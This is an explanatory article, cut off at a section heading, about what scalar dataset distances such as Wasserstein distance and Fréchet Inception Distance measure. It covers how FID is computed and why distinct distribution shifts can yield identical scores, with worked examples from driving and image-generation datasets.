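# What Wasserstein distance and Fréchet Inception Distance leave unsaid about how two datasets differ

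## What a distance between two datasets measures

A scalar distance between two datasets is a single number that measures how different they are. It is zero when they match and grows as they become more different. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use these distances to compare populations, to detect when the data a model receives in use have drifted from its training data, and to score image generators. One of the best known is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that one dataset's records must be moved to coincide with the other's. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a related measure, is the standard score for image generators.

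Suppose a developer of driving software has two sets of images: training data from the city where the company's cars have driven so far, and images from a city where the company wants to start. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* that the system's performance may drop to an unsafe level if the new location does not resemble the training data. The developer therefore wants to know whether the two sets differ, and by how much. The developer also wants to know how they differ (darker streets, more cyclists, a traffic sign that the first city lacks) and whether the difference matters for how the car drives. Timestamps, positions and existing labels help a little, but they can only show differences in categories that somebody thought of beforehand.

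### Samples, distributions and features

Each set of images is a *sample*, a finite number of images that the cars happened to collect. The sample comes from a *distribution*, which describes how probable different images are. For example, the probability that an image contains a tram might be one in fifty in one city and one in five in the other. Nobody can observe a distribution directly, and two samples from the same distribution still differ by chance. Asking whether the cities differ means asking whether their distributions differ. Such a difference is called a *distribution shift*. The developer compares the new dataset with the older one, which is called the *reference set*.

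Such shifts can occur even when little change is expected. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared road-test recordings from different weeks in the same region, with the same version of the driving software. They found more U-turns on the test routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary road changes that slowed the car.

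A distance between datasets needs a distance between single records, and comparing raw pixels gives a poor one. Two photographs of the same street taken one step apart differ at almost every pixel, though nothing of interest has changed. Researchers therefore usually pass each record through a trained neural network and keep a list of numbers it computes. Each number is a *feature*, the list is the record's *embedding*, and the space of these lists is the *feature space*. Lu and colleagues trained a network that turns a driving scene of 10 to 15 seconds into 64 numbers. When they picked a scene at random, its nearest neighbours in that space showed similar traffic. For example, slow cut-ins at close range were near others of the same kind.

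The *mean* of a dataset's features is the average of each feature over all records, and marks the centre of the dataset in feature space. The *covariance* is a table of how widely each feature spreads around its mean and how each pair of features varies together. If brightness and the number of visible pedestrians were two of the features, a positive covariance between them would mean that brighter images tend to show more pedestrians. For 64 features, the mean has 64 numbers and the covariance has 2,080 distinct entries.

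### The Wasserstein distance

Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem in 1781 as one of moving earth. In this picture, each dataset is a heap of one unit of earth, divided equally among its records. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn the first heap into the second, where the work of each move is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. SciPy's *wasserstein_distance*, a function in a widely used Python library, uses the same definition, with probability mass in place of earth.

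The computation starts by assigning a cost to each pair of records $x_i$ from the first dataset and $y_j$ from the second. The cost is $d(x_i,y_j)^p$, where $d$ is the distance between them and $p$ is a number of at least 1 that the user chooses. Doubling the distance doubles the cost when $p=1$ and quadruples it when $p=2$, so $p=2$ gives large distances more weight.

Next come the admissible plans. A plan is a table $P$ whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the share of mass that travels from $x_i$ to $y_j$. It is admissible if no entry is negative, if every $x_i$ gives away exactly the mass it had, and if every $y_j$ receives exactly the mass it should have. Leonid Kantorovich's contribution, in 1942, was to let the mass of one record split between several destinations, so that datasets of different sizes also become comparable. The admissible plan with the lowest total cost is the *transport plan*,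 or optimal coupling. For $n$ records against $m$ records, all with equal weight, the definition in *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), a textbook by Gabriel Peyré and Marco Cuturi, becomes

$$W_p=\Big(\min_{P}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}P_{ij}\,d(x_i,y_j)^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad P_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j}P_{ij}=\tfrac1n,\quad \sum_{i}P_{ij}=\tfrac1m .$$

The final root brings the result back to the units of $d$.

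Three photographs against three make this concrete. Let brightness be the only feature. The training photographs have brightness 1, 2 and 3, and those from the new city 2, 4 and 6. There are six ways to pair them off:

| Destinations of 1, 2 and 3 | Distances moved | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4.67 |
| 2, 6, 4 | 1, 4, 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 4, 2, 6 | 3, 0, 3 | 2 | 6 |
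| 6, 2, 4 | 5, 0, 1 | 2 | 8.67 |
| 4, 6, 2 | 3, 4, 1 | 2.67 | 8.67 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 5, 2, 1 | 2.67 | 10 |

The lowest average distance is 2, so $W_1=2$. The lowest average squared distance is 4.67, so $W_2=\sqrt{4.67}\approx 2.16$. A plan may also split a photograph's mass, but checking the one-to-one pairings is enough, because *Computational Optimal Transport* proves that some one-to-one pairing always reaches the minimum when the datasets have equal size and equal weights.

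For $p=1$, four of the six pairings tie. The first makes every photograph brighter. The fourth leaves the middle photograph unchanged and makes the darkest the brightest of all. The distance is 2 either way. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) describes a general version of this, in which moving all the points a certain distance gives the same total distance as moving half of them twice as far. For $p>1$ the tie disappears, and the only optimal pairing of distinct points on a line matches them in order from lowest to highest. Anyone with single-feature data can therefore sort both lists and average the gaps.

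Records with many features have no order to sort by, and there are too many pairings to try them all, since 70 records on each side already allow more than $10^{100}$. But finding the best pairing is a linear program, which means minimising a linear function under linear constraints, and standard solvers exist for this. Zehao Lu (2025) used one to extend SciPy's function from one feature to many in *Multi-Dimensional Wasserstein Distance Implementation in Scipy*.

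The result behaves as a distance should. It is the same in both directions, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. For $p=2$ and straight-line distance, *Computational Optimal Transport* shows that the squared Wasserstein distance equals the squared gap between the two means plus the squared distance that remains after both datasets are shifted to have the same mean. In the example, the means are 2 and 4, so the gap between them contributes 4 of the 4.67. The other 0.67 comes from the wider spread of brightness in the new city.

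### Kernels and classifiers

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) works with similarities between records in place of moving costs. The user chooses a kernel, a function $k$ that gives a high value to two similar records and a low value to two dissimilar ones. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) writes the squared MMD as

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)],$$

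where $X$ and $X'$ are random records from the first distribution, $Y$ and $Y'$ from the second, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The formula adds the typical similarity within each dataset and subtracts twice the typical similarity between them. If both come from the same distribution, the terms cancel. Whether a zero also proves that the distributions are equal depends on the kernel. According to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) the MMD is a true metric when the kernel is "characteristic", a property that the common Gaussian kernel has. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, the MMD requires no search for a cheapest plan.

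The *classifier two-sample test* measures how well a classifier can guess which dataset a record came from. In the version that Lopez-Paz and Oquab analysed in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), one labels every record with its dataset, shuffles the records, trains a classifier on one part to predict the label, and compares its accuracy on the rest with chance. If the distributions are equal, no classifier can do better than a coin toss on average. With 10,000 held-out records, chance alone gives the accuracy a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so 53% would be strong evidence of a difference. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) proves that the method is equivalent to an MMD test whose kernel comes from the classifier.

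### Uses of a single number

A scalar distance can rank pairs of datasets by how much they differ. Lu and colleagues trained classifiers to tell road-test scenes apart and reached 53.3% accuracy between different weeks in one region, against 66.5% between different regions in the same week. Since they held the software version fixed, the comparison mostly reflects the traffic, and it suggests that moving the car to another region changes its surroundings far more than waiting a week does. Lopez-Paz and Oquab proposed ranking generative models in the same way, where the best model is the one whose output a classifier cannot tell from real data.

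A developer can also use the distance as an alarm, investigating when it exceeds a set threshold. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) notes that the threshold usually depends on the sample sizes, since small samples scatter more. A common way to allow for this is to shuffle the dataset labels many times and recompute the distance after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffled distances that are at least as large as the real one.

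A p-value is a poor measure of the size of a shift, though. Lu and colleagues ran the classifier test, the MMD and $W_1$ on artificial data, once with a small local change and once with a change of the whole distribution. Each test gave the same p-value in both cases, 0.012 for the classifier and 0.016 for the other two, because these are the lowest values possible with the 60 to 80 shuffles they used. The classifier's accuracy did differ, at 53.1% for the local change and 64.9% for the change of the whole distribution.

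The same researchers used that accuracy to decide whether to continue the analysis. They took its excess over 50%, lowered it to allow for sampling error, and stopped if the result was below 0.01, because there was then no shift worth pursuing. They also stopped if it was above 0.1, because the datasets then differ almost everywhere and searching for particular regions of difference yields little. They therefore studied the weekly comparisons further, where the excess was about 0.03, but not the regional ones, where it was about 0.165.

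Training needs a single number because the usual algorithms adjust a model step by step to reduce it. The Wasserstein distance has an advantage here because it shrinks steadily as two clouds of points approach each other, even while they do not overlap, whereas measures that only compare probabilities place by place stay constant until the clouds meet. *Computational Optimal Transport* mentions the use of the Wasserstein distance as a loss for training classifiers, and Peyré treats it as a common language for losses and generative modelling.

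The lost detail does little harm for these purposes, because the decision depends only on whether the distance is larger or smaller, or above or below the limit. The developer with the two cities needs more information. Lu and colleagues prove that twice the excess accuracy is a lower bound on the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An accuracy of 66.5% thus implies that some set of traffic scenes is roughly 33 percentage points more common in one region than in the other, but it doesn't identify those scenes.

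Two datasets separated by a small distance can still differ in ways that matter. In the artificial data with the local change, where the classifier did only slightly better than chance, the event that stood in for a performance problem occurred in 34.7% of cases in the first dataset and 41.0% in the second. A developer who relied on the first dataset would have underestimated the rate in the second by 6.3 percentage points. A scalar distance shows only that two datasets differ. The practical question is how much researchers can then find out about what the difference is and whether it matters.

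## How Fréchet Inception Distance arose and how it is computed

FID grew out of a practical problem with *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), image generators that produce images easily once trained but offer no way to compute how probable any particular image is. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which uses two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a real or generated image and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between making the discriminator better at separating real from generated images and changing the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes.

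Researchers needed that probability to compute their usual score, the *likelihood*, which is the probability the model gives to real images it had not seen in training. As a substitute, Goodfellow and colleagues used a *Parzen window estimate*, which places a small bell-shaped bump on every generated image, treats the sum of the bumps as the model's distribution, and computes the likelihood of the real images under it. They admitted that the method works poorly for data with many dimensions, but used it because they knew of nothing better.

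Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, showed how misleading Parzen window estimates of log-likelihood can be. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the GAN scored 225, samples from the true distribution scored 243, and a simple model built by clustering the training images scored 313. The estimate is of little use for choosing a generator if it ranks the clustering model above real digits.

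Even an exact likelihood would not have shown which model makes better pictures. Theis and colleagues imagined a model that draws from a good generator 1% of the time and outputs noise otherwise. Its log-likelihood is at most $\log 100\approx 4.61$ below the good generator's, a small gap given that the log-likelihoods of different models of 32-by-32 photographs can differ by thousands.

The remaining option was to have people judge the images. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to tell generated images from real ones. They found that the results depended on how the task was set up and how motivated the workers were. Workers who got feedback on their mistakes became better at finding flaws, which made the same generator look worse.

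### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues therefore proposed an automatic score based on Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 categories. For each image $x$ the classifier outputs $p(y\mid x)$, a probability for every category $y$. If an image shows a recognisable object, most of the probability should fall on a few categories. If the generator's output is varied, the average of these probabilities over all images, $p(y)$, should spread over many categories. The *Inception Score* combines the two requirements:

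$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\Big).$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities for one image depart from the average. Suppose a generator produces clear images of ten categories equally often, and the classifier gives each image probability 1 for its own category. The average probability for each category is one tenth, so the sum is $\log 10$ and the score is 10. A generator scores 1 if it produces only clear images of one category, or if its images all leave the classifier equally undecided, because in both cases the probabilities for each image match the average.

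The Inception Score agreed reasonably well with human judgement. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, workers told real images from generated ones with 78.7% accuracy. When Salimans and colleagues kept only the 1% of samples that scored best, accuracy fell to 71.4%. They recommended computing the score on about 50,000 images, since part of it measures variety. They also warned against training a generator to maximise the score, because the generator would then produce images that exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

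But the Inception Score doesn't compare generated images with real ones. A generator meant to produce street scenes could score very well with sharp pictures of a thousand kinds of animals and household objects. The score also ignores variety within a category. As Lucic, Kurach and colleagues pointed out in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), a model that produces a single image per category can have a perfect Inception Score.

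### From images to FID

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, kept the classifier and added the comparison with real data. Their main subject was a training method in which the generator and the discriminator learn at different speeds, and they needed a measure to show that it helped. They computed FID as follows:

1. Pass every image of the training dataset through Inception-v3, a version of the classifier, and keep the output of its last pooling layer. This layer comes shortly before the category probabilities and gives 2,048 features per image.
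2. Compute the mean $m_w$ and the covariance $C_w$ of these features.
3. Generate 50,000 images, pass them through the same network, and compute their mean $m$ and covariance $C$.
4. Insert the four quantities into the formula

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert m-m_w\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C+C_w-2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big).$$

By the third step, the computation no longer uses the individual images. Each dataset, however large, is represented only by 2,048 averages and about 2.1 million distinct entries of a covariance matrix.

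The formula gives the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians, which are bell-shaped distributions fully determined by their mean and covariance. The first term is the squared distance between the two means. It grows when the generated images have, on average, more or less of some feature than the real ones. In the second term, $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. The diagonal of a covariance holds the variance of each feature, so $\mathrm{Tr}(C+C_w)$ is the total spread of both datasets. The matrix square root $(C\,C_w)^{1/2}$ is the table that gives $C\,C_w$ when multiplied by itself, and subtracting it twice removes the spread that the datasets share. If the covariances are equal, the second term is zero.

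With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(m-m_w)^2+(\sigma-\sigma_w)^2$, where $\sigma$ and $\sigma_w$ are the standard deviations. The two sets of photographs from the previous section, with brightness 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 6, have standard deviations of about 0.82 and 1.63, so the formula gives 4.67. The squared Wasserstein distance between the sets themselves is also 4.67. The two values agree because the second set is the first set doubled, and they generally differ when the datasets have less similar shapes.

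With several features, the distance also depends on how they vary together. For example, brightness and the number of pedestrians might each have the same mean and a variance of 1 in both datasets. If the two features are uncorrelated in one dataset and have a correlation of 0.8 in the other, the distance is about 0.42.

Heusel and colleagues wrote the left side of the formula as $d^2$, and researchers report this squared value as FID, without taking the root.

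FID keeps only the mean and the covariance of the features. Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are equal when every function in a sufficiently rich family has the same average under both. If the family consists of polynomials, these averages are the *moments*, which are the averages of single features, of products of two features, of products of three, and so on. They stopped after the second moments for what they called practical reasons. The third moments alone would add about 1.4 billion numbers for 2,048 features. They then chose the Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, which means that it assumes the least beyond those two. The distance between two Gaussians also has a closed formula, so computing it requires no search for a transport plan. These reasons don't establish that the features of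 real images follow a Gaussian, which remains an assumption. Any difference that leaves both the mean and the covariance unchanged adds nothing to FID.

### Six ways to damage a dataset

Heusel and colleagues tested the new measure on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. They computed the reference mean and covariance from all its images, then drew 50,000 at random and damaged them in six ways, each at four levels.

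| Disturbance | What it changes | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Blends random values into the image | 0, 25, 50, 75% noise |
| Gaussian blur | Smooths the image | Width 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| Black rectangles | Covers five random places | Size 0, 25, 50, 75% of the image size |
| Swirl | Twists the image around its centre | Strength 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Turns random pixels black or white | 0, 10, 20, 30% of pixels |
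| ImageNet contamination | Replaces faces with ImageNet pictures | 0, 25, 50, 75% of images |

FID rose with the level of every disturbance. The Inception Score, converted into a distance for the comparison, fluctuated or stayed flat in some cases and moved in the wrong direction in the worst. It can fail this way because it is computed without real data. For example, contaminating a set of faces with pictures from 1,000 categories makes the classifier's predictions more varied, so the Inception Score improves even though the set has become a worse collection of faces.

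Heusel and colleagues concluded that FID is consistent with human judgement. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it compared FID with levels of damage they set themselves rather than with people's ratings.

Heusel and colleagues raised the FID both by blurring every face photograph, which kept the same people in the set, and by replacing some photographs with unrelated pictures, which left the remaining faces unchanged. The score alone does not show which change caused an increase, but they knew because they had made the changes themselves. A researcher who measures a new generator has only the score, and a high value may come from blurred images, pictures that do not belong in the set, or several faults at once.

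### How FID became the standard

Heusel and colleagues were the first to rank generators by FID. On CelebA, a common GAN design reached 12.5 with their training method and 21.4 with the ordinary one. They also ended each training run when FID stopped falling, so FID already influenced which version of a model they reported.

Lucic and colleagues used FID on a much larger scale. They first tested whether it penalises missing variety by removing whole categories from a dataset of real images, and FID rose sharply as they removed more. They then compared seven kinds of GAN and one generator of another type on four datasets. They gave the models the same or similar network designs and trained each with 100 random choices of training settings. They then retrained the best version of each model 50 times from different random starting points. Repeating the whole study would take about 6.85 years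 on a single graphics processor.

No method had the best FID on every dataset. The Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, which uses an estimate of the Wasserstein distance in training, had the best FID on CelebA, at 30.0. On MNIST its FID was the worst of the seven GANs, at 20.3 compared with 6.7 for the best. After enough attempts to find good settings, most methods reached similar FIDs, and a weaker method with a large computing budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget. Lucic and colleagues concluded that a single best FID is little evidence of how good a method is, and that researchers should report the range of results for a stated computing budget. They considered FID a reasonable measure with one major drawback, which is that a program that only stored the training images and returned them would have an excellent score.

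FID requires only images, so it also works for generators other than GANs, such as *diffusion models*, which start from noise and remove it step by step. Researchers could therefore keep using FID as the technology changed and compare new results with old ones.

The recipe extends to other data wherever a trained network can supply features. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, describe several versions:

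- *Fréchet Video Distance* (FVD, 2018) uses features from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions in video.
- *Fréchet Audio Distance* (FAD, 2018) compares sets of sound recordings.
- *Protein FID* (2025) compares protein structures through features from the protein model ESM3. Its developers wanted to detect generators that produce only a narrow range of easily foldable structures.

A similar measure for molecules, the Fréchet ChemNet Distance, also dates from 2018. All of these measures fit a Gaussian to each dataset's features and produce one number.

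### FID in 2025 and 2026

FID remains the usual measure for image generators. In the survey *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026), Strasman calls it widely used but advises reading it as a practical measure of image quality, not as an estimate of the distance between the original distributions. Some researchers also report other scores. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026), for example, adds three, including the kernel inception distance, an MMD computed on Inception features.

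Developers also use FID to decide which technical shortcuts to adopt. Diffusion models are slow because they need many steps, and according to Lee and Kim, researchers accept a faster sampling method if its FID is no higher than before. The researchers take this as evidence that image quality has not suffered, but Lee and Kim dispute that inference.

FID scores on ImageNet have become hard to interpret. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, measured against its training set. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower, yet their images remain clearly distinguishable from real ones. A generator can score better than real photographs because FID compares only means and covariances, and its output can match those of the training set more closely than a new set of photographs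 does.

Yang and colleagues trained generators to minimise the Fréchet distance directly. A reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, but one training step handles perhaps a thousand. In one version of their method, they therefore keep the features of the latest 50,000 or so generated images, compute the distance over all of them, and adjust the generator using only the newest batch. With this method and Inception features, a generator that produces each image in a single step reached an FID of 0.72. Training on features from more modern networks gave better-looking images but a worse FID.

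Such training improves images but makes FID a less independent check. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for cases where a generator matches the statistics of the features used in training but improves much more slowly on features from other networks. When a generator is trained this way, a low FID partly reflects how closely it was fitted to the 2,048 Inception features, so a fair comparison needs a network that was not used in training.

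## Why different changes can give the same distance

In the experiment by Heusel and colleagues, FID alone was not enough to distinguish blurred faces from unrelated pictures, because a distance reduces two distributions to one number, and many different pairs of distributions give the same number. Even a researcher who knows the exact distance cannot work out the change from it alone.

### Four changes with a distance of 1

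Suppose the developer comparing street photographs from two cities describes each photograph by its brightness and how crowded the street is, on scales where the reference set averages 0. In the reference set, the two features are independent, and each follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2.

As long as the features stay independent, the Fréchet distance is the single-feature formula added up over both features. If $m_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of brightness in the new dataset, and $m_2$ and $\sigma_2$ those of crowding, the distance is

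$$m_1^2+m_2^2+(\sigma_1-2)^2+(\sigma_2-2)^2 .$$

Four new datasets each change one of these values:

| Dataset | Change | Effect on the photographs | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean brightness rises from 0 to 1 | Brighter on average | $1^2=1$ |
| B | Mean crowding rises from 0 to 1 | Busier streets on average | $1^2=1$ |
| C | Spread of brightness falls from 2 to 1 | Fewer very dark or very bright scenes | $(1-2)^2=1$ |
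| D | Spread of brightness rises from 2 to 3 | More very dark or very bright scenes | $(3-2)^2=1$ |

The developer would want to respond differently to each dataset. Dataset B may call for more training images with pedestrians. In dataset D, 18% of the photographs fall below −4 or above 4 on the brightness scale, compared with 5% in the reference set, so the driving system will often have to work in light that was rare in its training data. In dataset C, fewer than one photograph in 10,000 falls outside that range, and the training data already covers nearly everything in it.

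The distance also doesn't depend on the sign of a shift. If mean brightness falls to −1 instead of rising to 1, the square is still 1, so a darker city and a brighter one get the same score. Many other changes also give a distance of 1, such as raising mean brightness by 0.6 and mean crowding by 0.8, since $0.36+0.64=1$. So does a Gaussian dataset that keeps both means and both spreads but in which crowded streets tend to be bright, if the correlation is about 0.65. FID depends on millions of means and covariances, so far more combinations of changes can give the same score.

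All the datasets are Gaussian, so the Fréchet distance equals the true squared 2-Wasserstein distance, and the ties do not come from a poor approximation. According to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026), Maurice Fréchet observed in 1957 that the single-feature formula also holds for pairs of non-Gaussian distributions that differ only in position and width. If brightness were spread evenly over an interval, shifting the interval could give the same distance as stretching it.

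The direction of the difference is lost only in the last step, when the formula adds everything up. Lee and Kim point out that the means and covariances still contain it, which is why their method can split the distance by direction. Features from another network, or another distance formula, would change the total but still give only one number.

### Opposite faults in image generators

Opposite changes can also give nearly the same FID in real image features. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) took Inception features of real images and multiplied their deviations from the mean by a constant. Factors of 0.8 and 1.1 gave almost the same FID, although the first shrinks the spread and the second stretches it. Under the FID formula, 0.8 should match 1.2. The match probably fell at 1.1 because each sample had only 2,500 images and the sampling error in FID grows with the spread. A factor of 0.9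 gave a slightly lower, and so better, FID than the unaltered features (19.43 against 19.50).

A generator's images can have too little spread, so that they are too alike, or too much, so that they stray from the real data. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) objected early on that FID cannot tell these two faults apart.

Chen produced both faults with one generator by changing its *guidance*, a setting that ties images more closely to the requested category but makes them less varied. Over six ImageNet categories, FID was lowest at a guidance of 2 and higher at both 1 and 8. At 1 the images scattered too widely, and at 8 they lost most of their variety. A developer who had only the FID at one of these settings would not know whether to raise or lower the guidance. Comparing the scores of the two faults would not help either, because with a second generator, FID was higher at a guidance of 16 than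 at 1 for five categories but lower for the sixth.

### A difference that adds nothing to the distance

A Fréchet distance of 0 does not prove that two distributions are identical, although a Wasserstein distance of 0 does. For example, half the photographs in a new dataset could have brightness −2 and the other half 2, as if the cars had driven only at dusk and at noon, with crowding unchanged. The mean brightness is 0, and since every photograph lies exactly 2 away from it, the standard deviation is 2. Both values match the reference set, so the Fréchet distance is 0. Yet the new dataset has no photographs of medium brightness, which are common in the reference set.

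The true squared 2-Wasserstein distance is about 1.62. The cheapest plan keeps the photographs in order of brightness, so it sends the darker half of the reference set to −2 and the brighter half to 2. A photograph with brightness $x$ then moves by the gap between $|x|$ and 2, and the average squared move is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(|x|-2)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[x^2]-4\,\mathbb{E}|x|+4\approx 4-4\cdot 1.596+4\approx 1.62,$$

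where 1.596 is the average of $|x|$ for a Gaussian with standard deviation 2. Datasets A to D each have a true squared distance of 1. The Fréchet distance thus gives its best possible score to the dataset that lies furthest from the reference set.

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* cites Gelbrich's 1990 proof that the Fréchet distance never exceeds the true squared 2-Wasserstein distance, whatever the two distributions look like. When computed from exact means and covariances, the Fréchet distance can therefore understate a difference but not overstate it.

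Horak, Yu and Salimi-Khorshidi (2020), in *Topology Distance*, used simulated points to demonstrate the problem. They drew five sets of 600 points from a single Gaussian and five from a mixture of two Gaussians with the same overall mean and variance, then computed the distance between every pair of sets. FID could not separate the single Gaussian from the mixture, and the kernel inception distance performed similarly. Their own measure separated them clearly. It links points within a certain distance of each other, raises that distance step by step, and records when separate clusters merge, so it depends on how the points clump together, which the mean and variance don't determine.

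Chen gives a short proof that nearly every distribution has an FID of 0 from some different distribution. If the original isn't Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, some non-Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance is. The only condition is that the features vary and have finite variance.

*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for constructing a small set of points at a Fréchet distance of 0 from a reference set. For the two-feature reference set, it gives four photographs. Two have average crowding, with brightness −2.83 in one and 2.83 in the other. The other two have average brightness, with crowding −2.83 in one and 2.83 in the other. A generator that produced only these four, equally often, would have a Fréchet distance of 0.

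Berthet and colleagues used the recipe to attack FID. They started with 4,096 copies of one image and altered the pixels slightly to move the features towards the prescribed points. FID fell to 11.2% of its original value, although the images still looked like identical copies of the original.

Chen began with random noise instead and adjusted 512 images to match the mean and covariance of a sample from ImageNet. The images remained unrecognisable but reached an FID of 24.7, while 512 real images from outside that sample scored 58.6. This comparison favours the noise, because Chen fitted it to the same sample used for scoring, whereas the real images had the usual sampling error. But it shows that images can get a better FID than real photographs without depicting anything.

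Berthet and colleagues propose replacing FID with a *sliced Wasserstein distance*. The method projects all features onto a line in a random direction, sorts the projected values of both datasets, averages the squared gaps, and repeats this for many directions. The underlying distance is 0 only if the distributions are identical. In the attack with the copied image, the score fell to 31.1% of its original value, a smaller drop than FID's. But the result is still one number, and because the random directions treat all features alike, a shift of 1 in brightness and a shift of 1 in crowding still give the same distance.

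### A few large moves or many small ones

The Wasserstein distance also has ties that depend on the power $p$. Take 100 photographs that all have brightness 0, and change them in one of three ways:

| Change in brightness | $W_1$ | $W_2^2$ | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 photographs move by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten photographs move by 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| One photograph moves by 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

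A new camera setting might cause a small change in every photograph, and a few drives into low sun might cause a large change in ten. For $p=1$ these two cases give the same distance. For $p=2$ they differ by a factor of ten, but a single photograph moving by 10 gives the same distance as all 100 moving by 1. The last column shows the limit for very large $p$, which depends only on the longest move and not on how many photographs moved that far.

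The choice of $p$ determines how many small moves count as much as one large move. A move of 10 counts as much as ten moves of 1 when $p=1$, and as much as a hundred when $p=2$. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) describes this as adjusting the sensitivity to outliers. A developer who worries about rare, extreme scenes has good reason to choose a larger $p$. In this example, computing the distance for many values of $p$ would show how many photographs moved and how far, but not whether they became brighter or darker, or whether brightness changed at all. If the same photographs had moved by the same amounts in crowding instead, the distance would be the same for every $p$.

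### What the transport plan adds

Computing a Wasserstein distance produces a transport plan as well as a number. The plans for datasets A to D differ enough that anyone who plotted the moves could tell the four datasets apart. In A, each photograph's match is brighter by 1, and in B it is more crowded by 1. In C, each match is half as far from average brightness as the original photograph, and in D it is one and a half times as far.

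This works because there are only two features and both have names. For two sets of 10,000 photographs, the plan is a table with 100 million entries, none of which corresponds to a property such as brightness. With Inception features, each match gives a list of 2,048 differences in unnamed quantities. The developer could look at matched pairs, but would still have to work out what most of them have in common. The two datasets already contain everything about the shift, even without the plan, but the developer wants a description short enough to understand.

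Kulinski and Inouye (2022) similarly argue in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* that the optimal transport map can be arbitrarily complex, in which case it explains little. The usual shortcut, comparing the two means, is too simple. It would identify the changes in A and B but miss those in C and D, where the means stay the same.

Kulinski and Inouye also stress that many maps can turn one dataset into the other. For example, replacing each brightness $x$ with $1-x$ turns the reference set into dataset A just as well as adding 1 does, though it makes the darkest photographs the brightest. The transport plan is the map with the least movement, which is a reasonable convention but not evidence of how any particular street changed.

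The plan alone also does not determine which records account for most of the distance. Naumann and colleagues modelled a fluid flowing through a narrow passage and compared its position at two moments for several values of $p$. The plans were roughly the same each time, but the fluid in the passage contributed more to the distance as $p$ grew. When they compared red and white wines, the features that contributed most also changed considerably between $p=1$ and $p=4$. They therefore use the plan only as a starting point for dividing the distance among records and features.

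### Wrong, blind and uninformative numbers

A distance can fail in three ways, which need different remedies. First, the number can be *wrong*, meaning that the value computed from samples differs from the distance between the full distributions. More data or a better estimator can correct this. Chen compared two samples of features from real CIFAR-10 images, for which the true FID is 0. The computed FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each sample and 1.99 with 25,000. The Wasserstein distance can be even harder to estimate. Berthet and colleagues cite a result showing that the error for $n$ records with $d$ features shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many records with 10 features, and far more with 2,048.

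The distance is *blind* to a real difference that contributes nothing to it. Chen repeated the comparison after replacing one of the real samples with artificial features that formed two clumps but came from a distribution with the same mean and covariance. FID was 24.5 with 2,000 records and 2.00 with 25,000, practically the same as for the real images. The additional data removed most of the sampling error but did not reveal the clumps, which only a different measure can detect. Chen's own test, which compares how similar the records are within each dataset, detected them in all 20 repetitions with 2,000 records.

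A distance can also be correct and respond to a difference, yet be uninformative about what changed. The value 1 for datasets A to D is the true squared 2-Wasserstein distance, calculated from exact means and standard deviations, so collecting more photographs would not change it. Another distance might separate A from C, but it would give equal values for other changes, and the developer still could not learn from its value that the streets in dataset B are more crowded. To find that out, the developer needs a method that reports more than the total, such as the contribution of each feature or examples of the photographs that differ.

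## How the feature extractor, reference set and sample size shape the score

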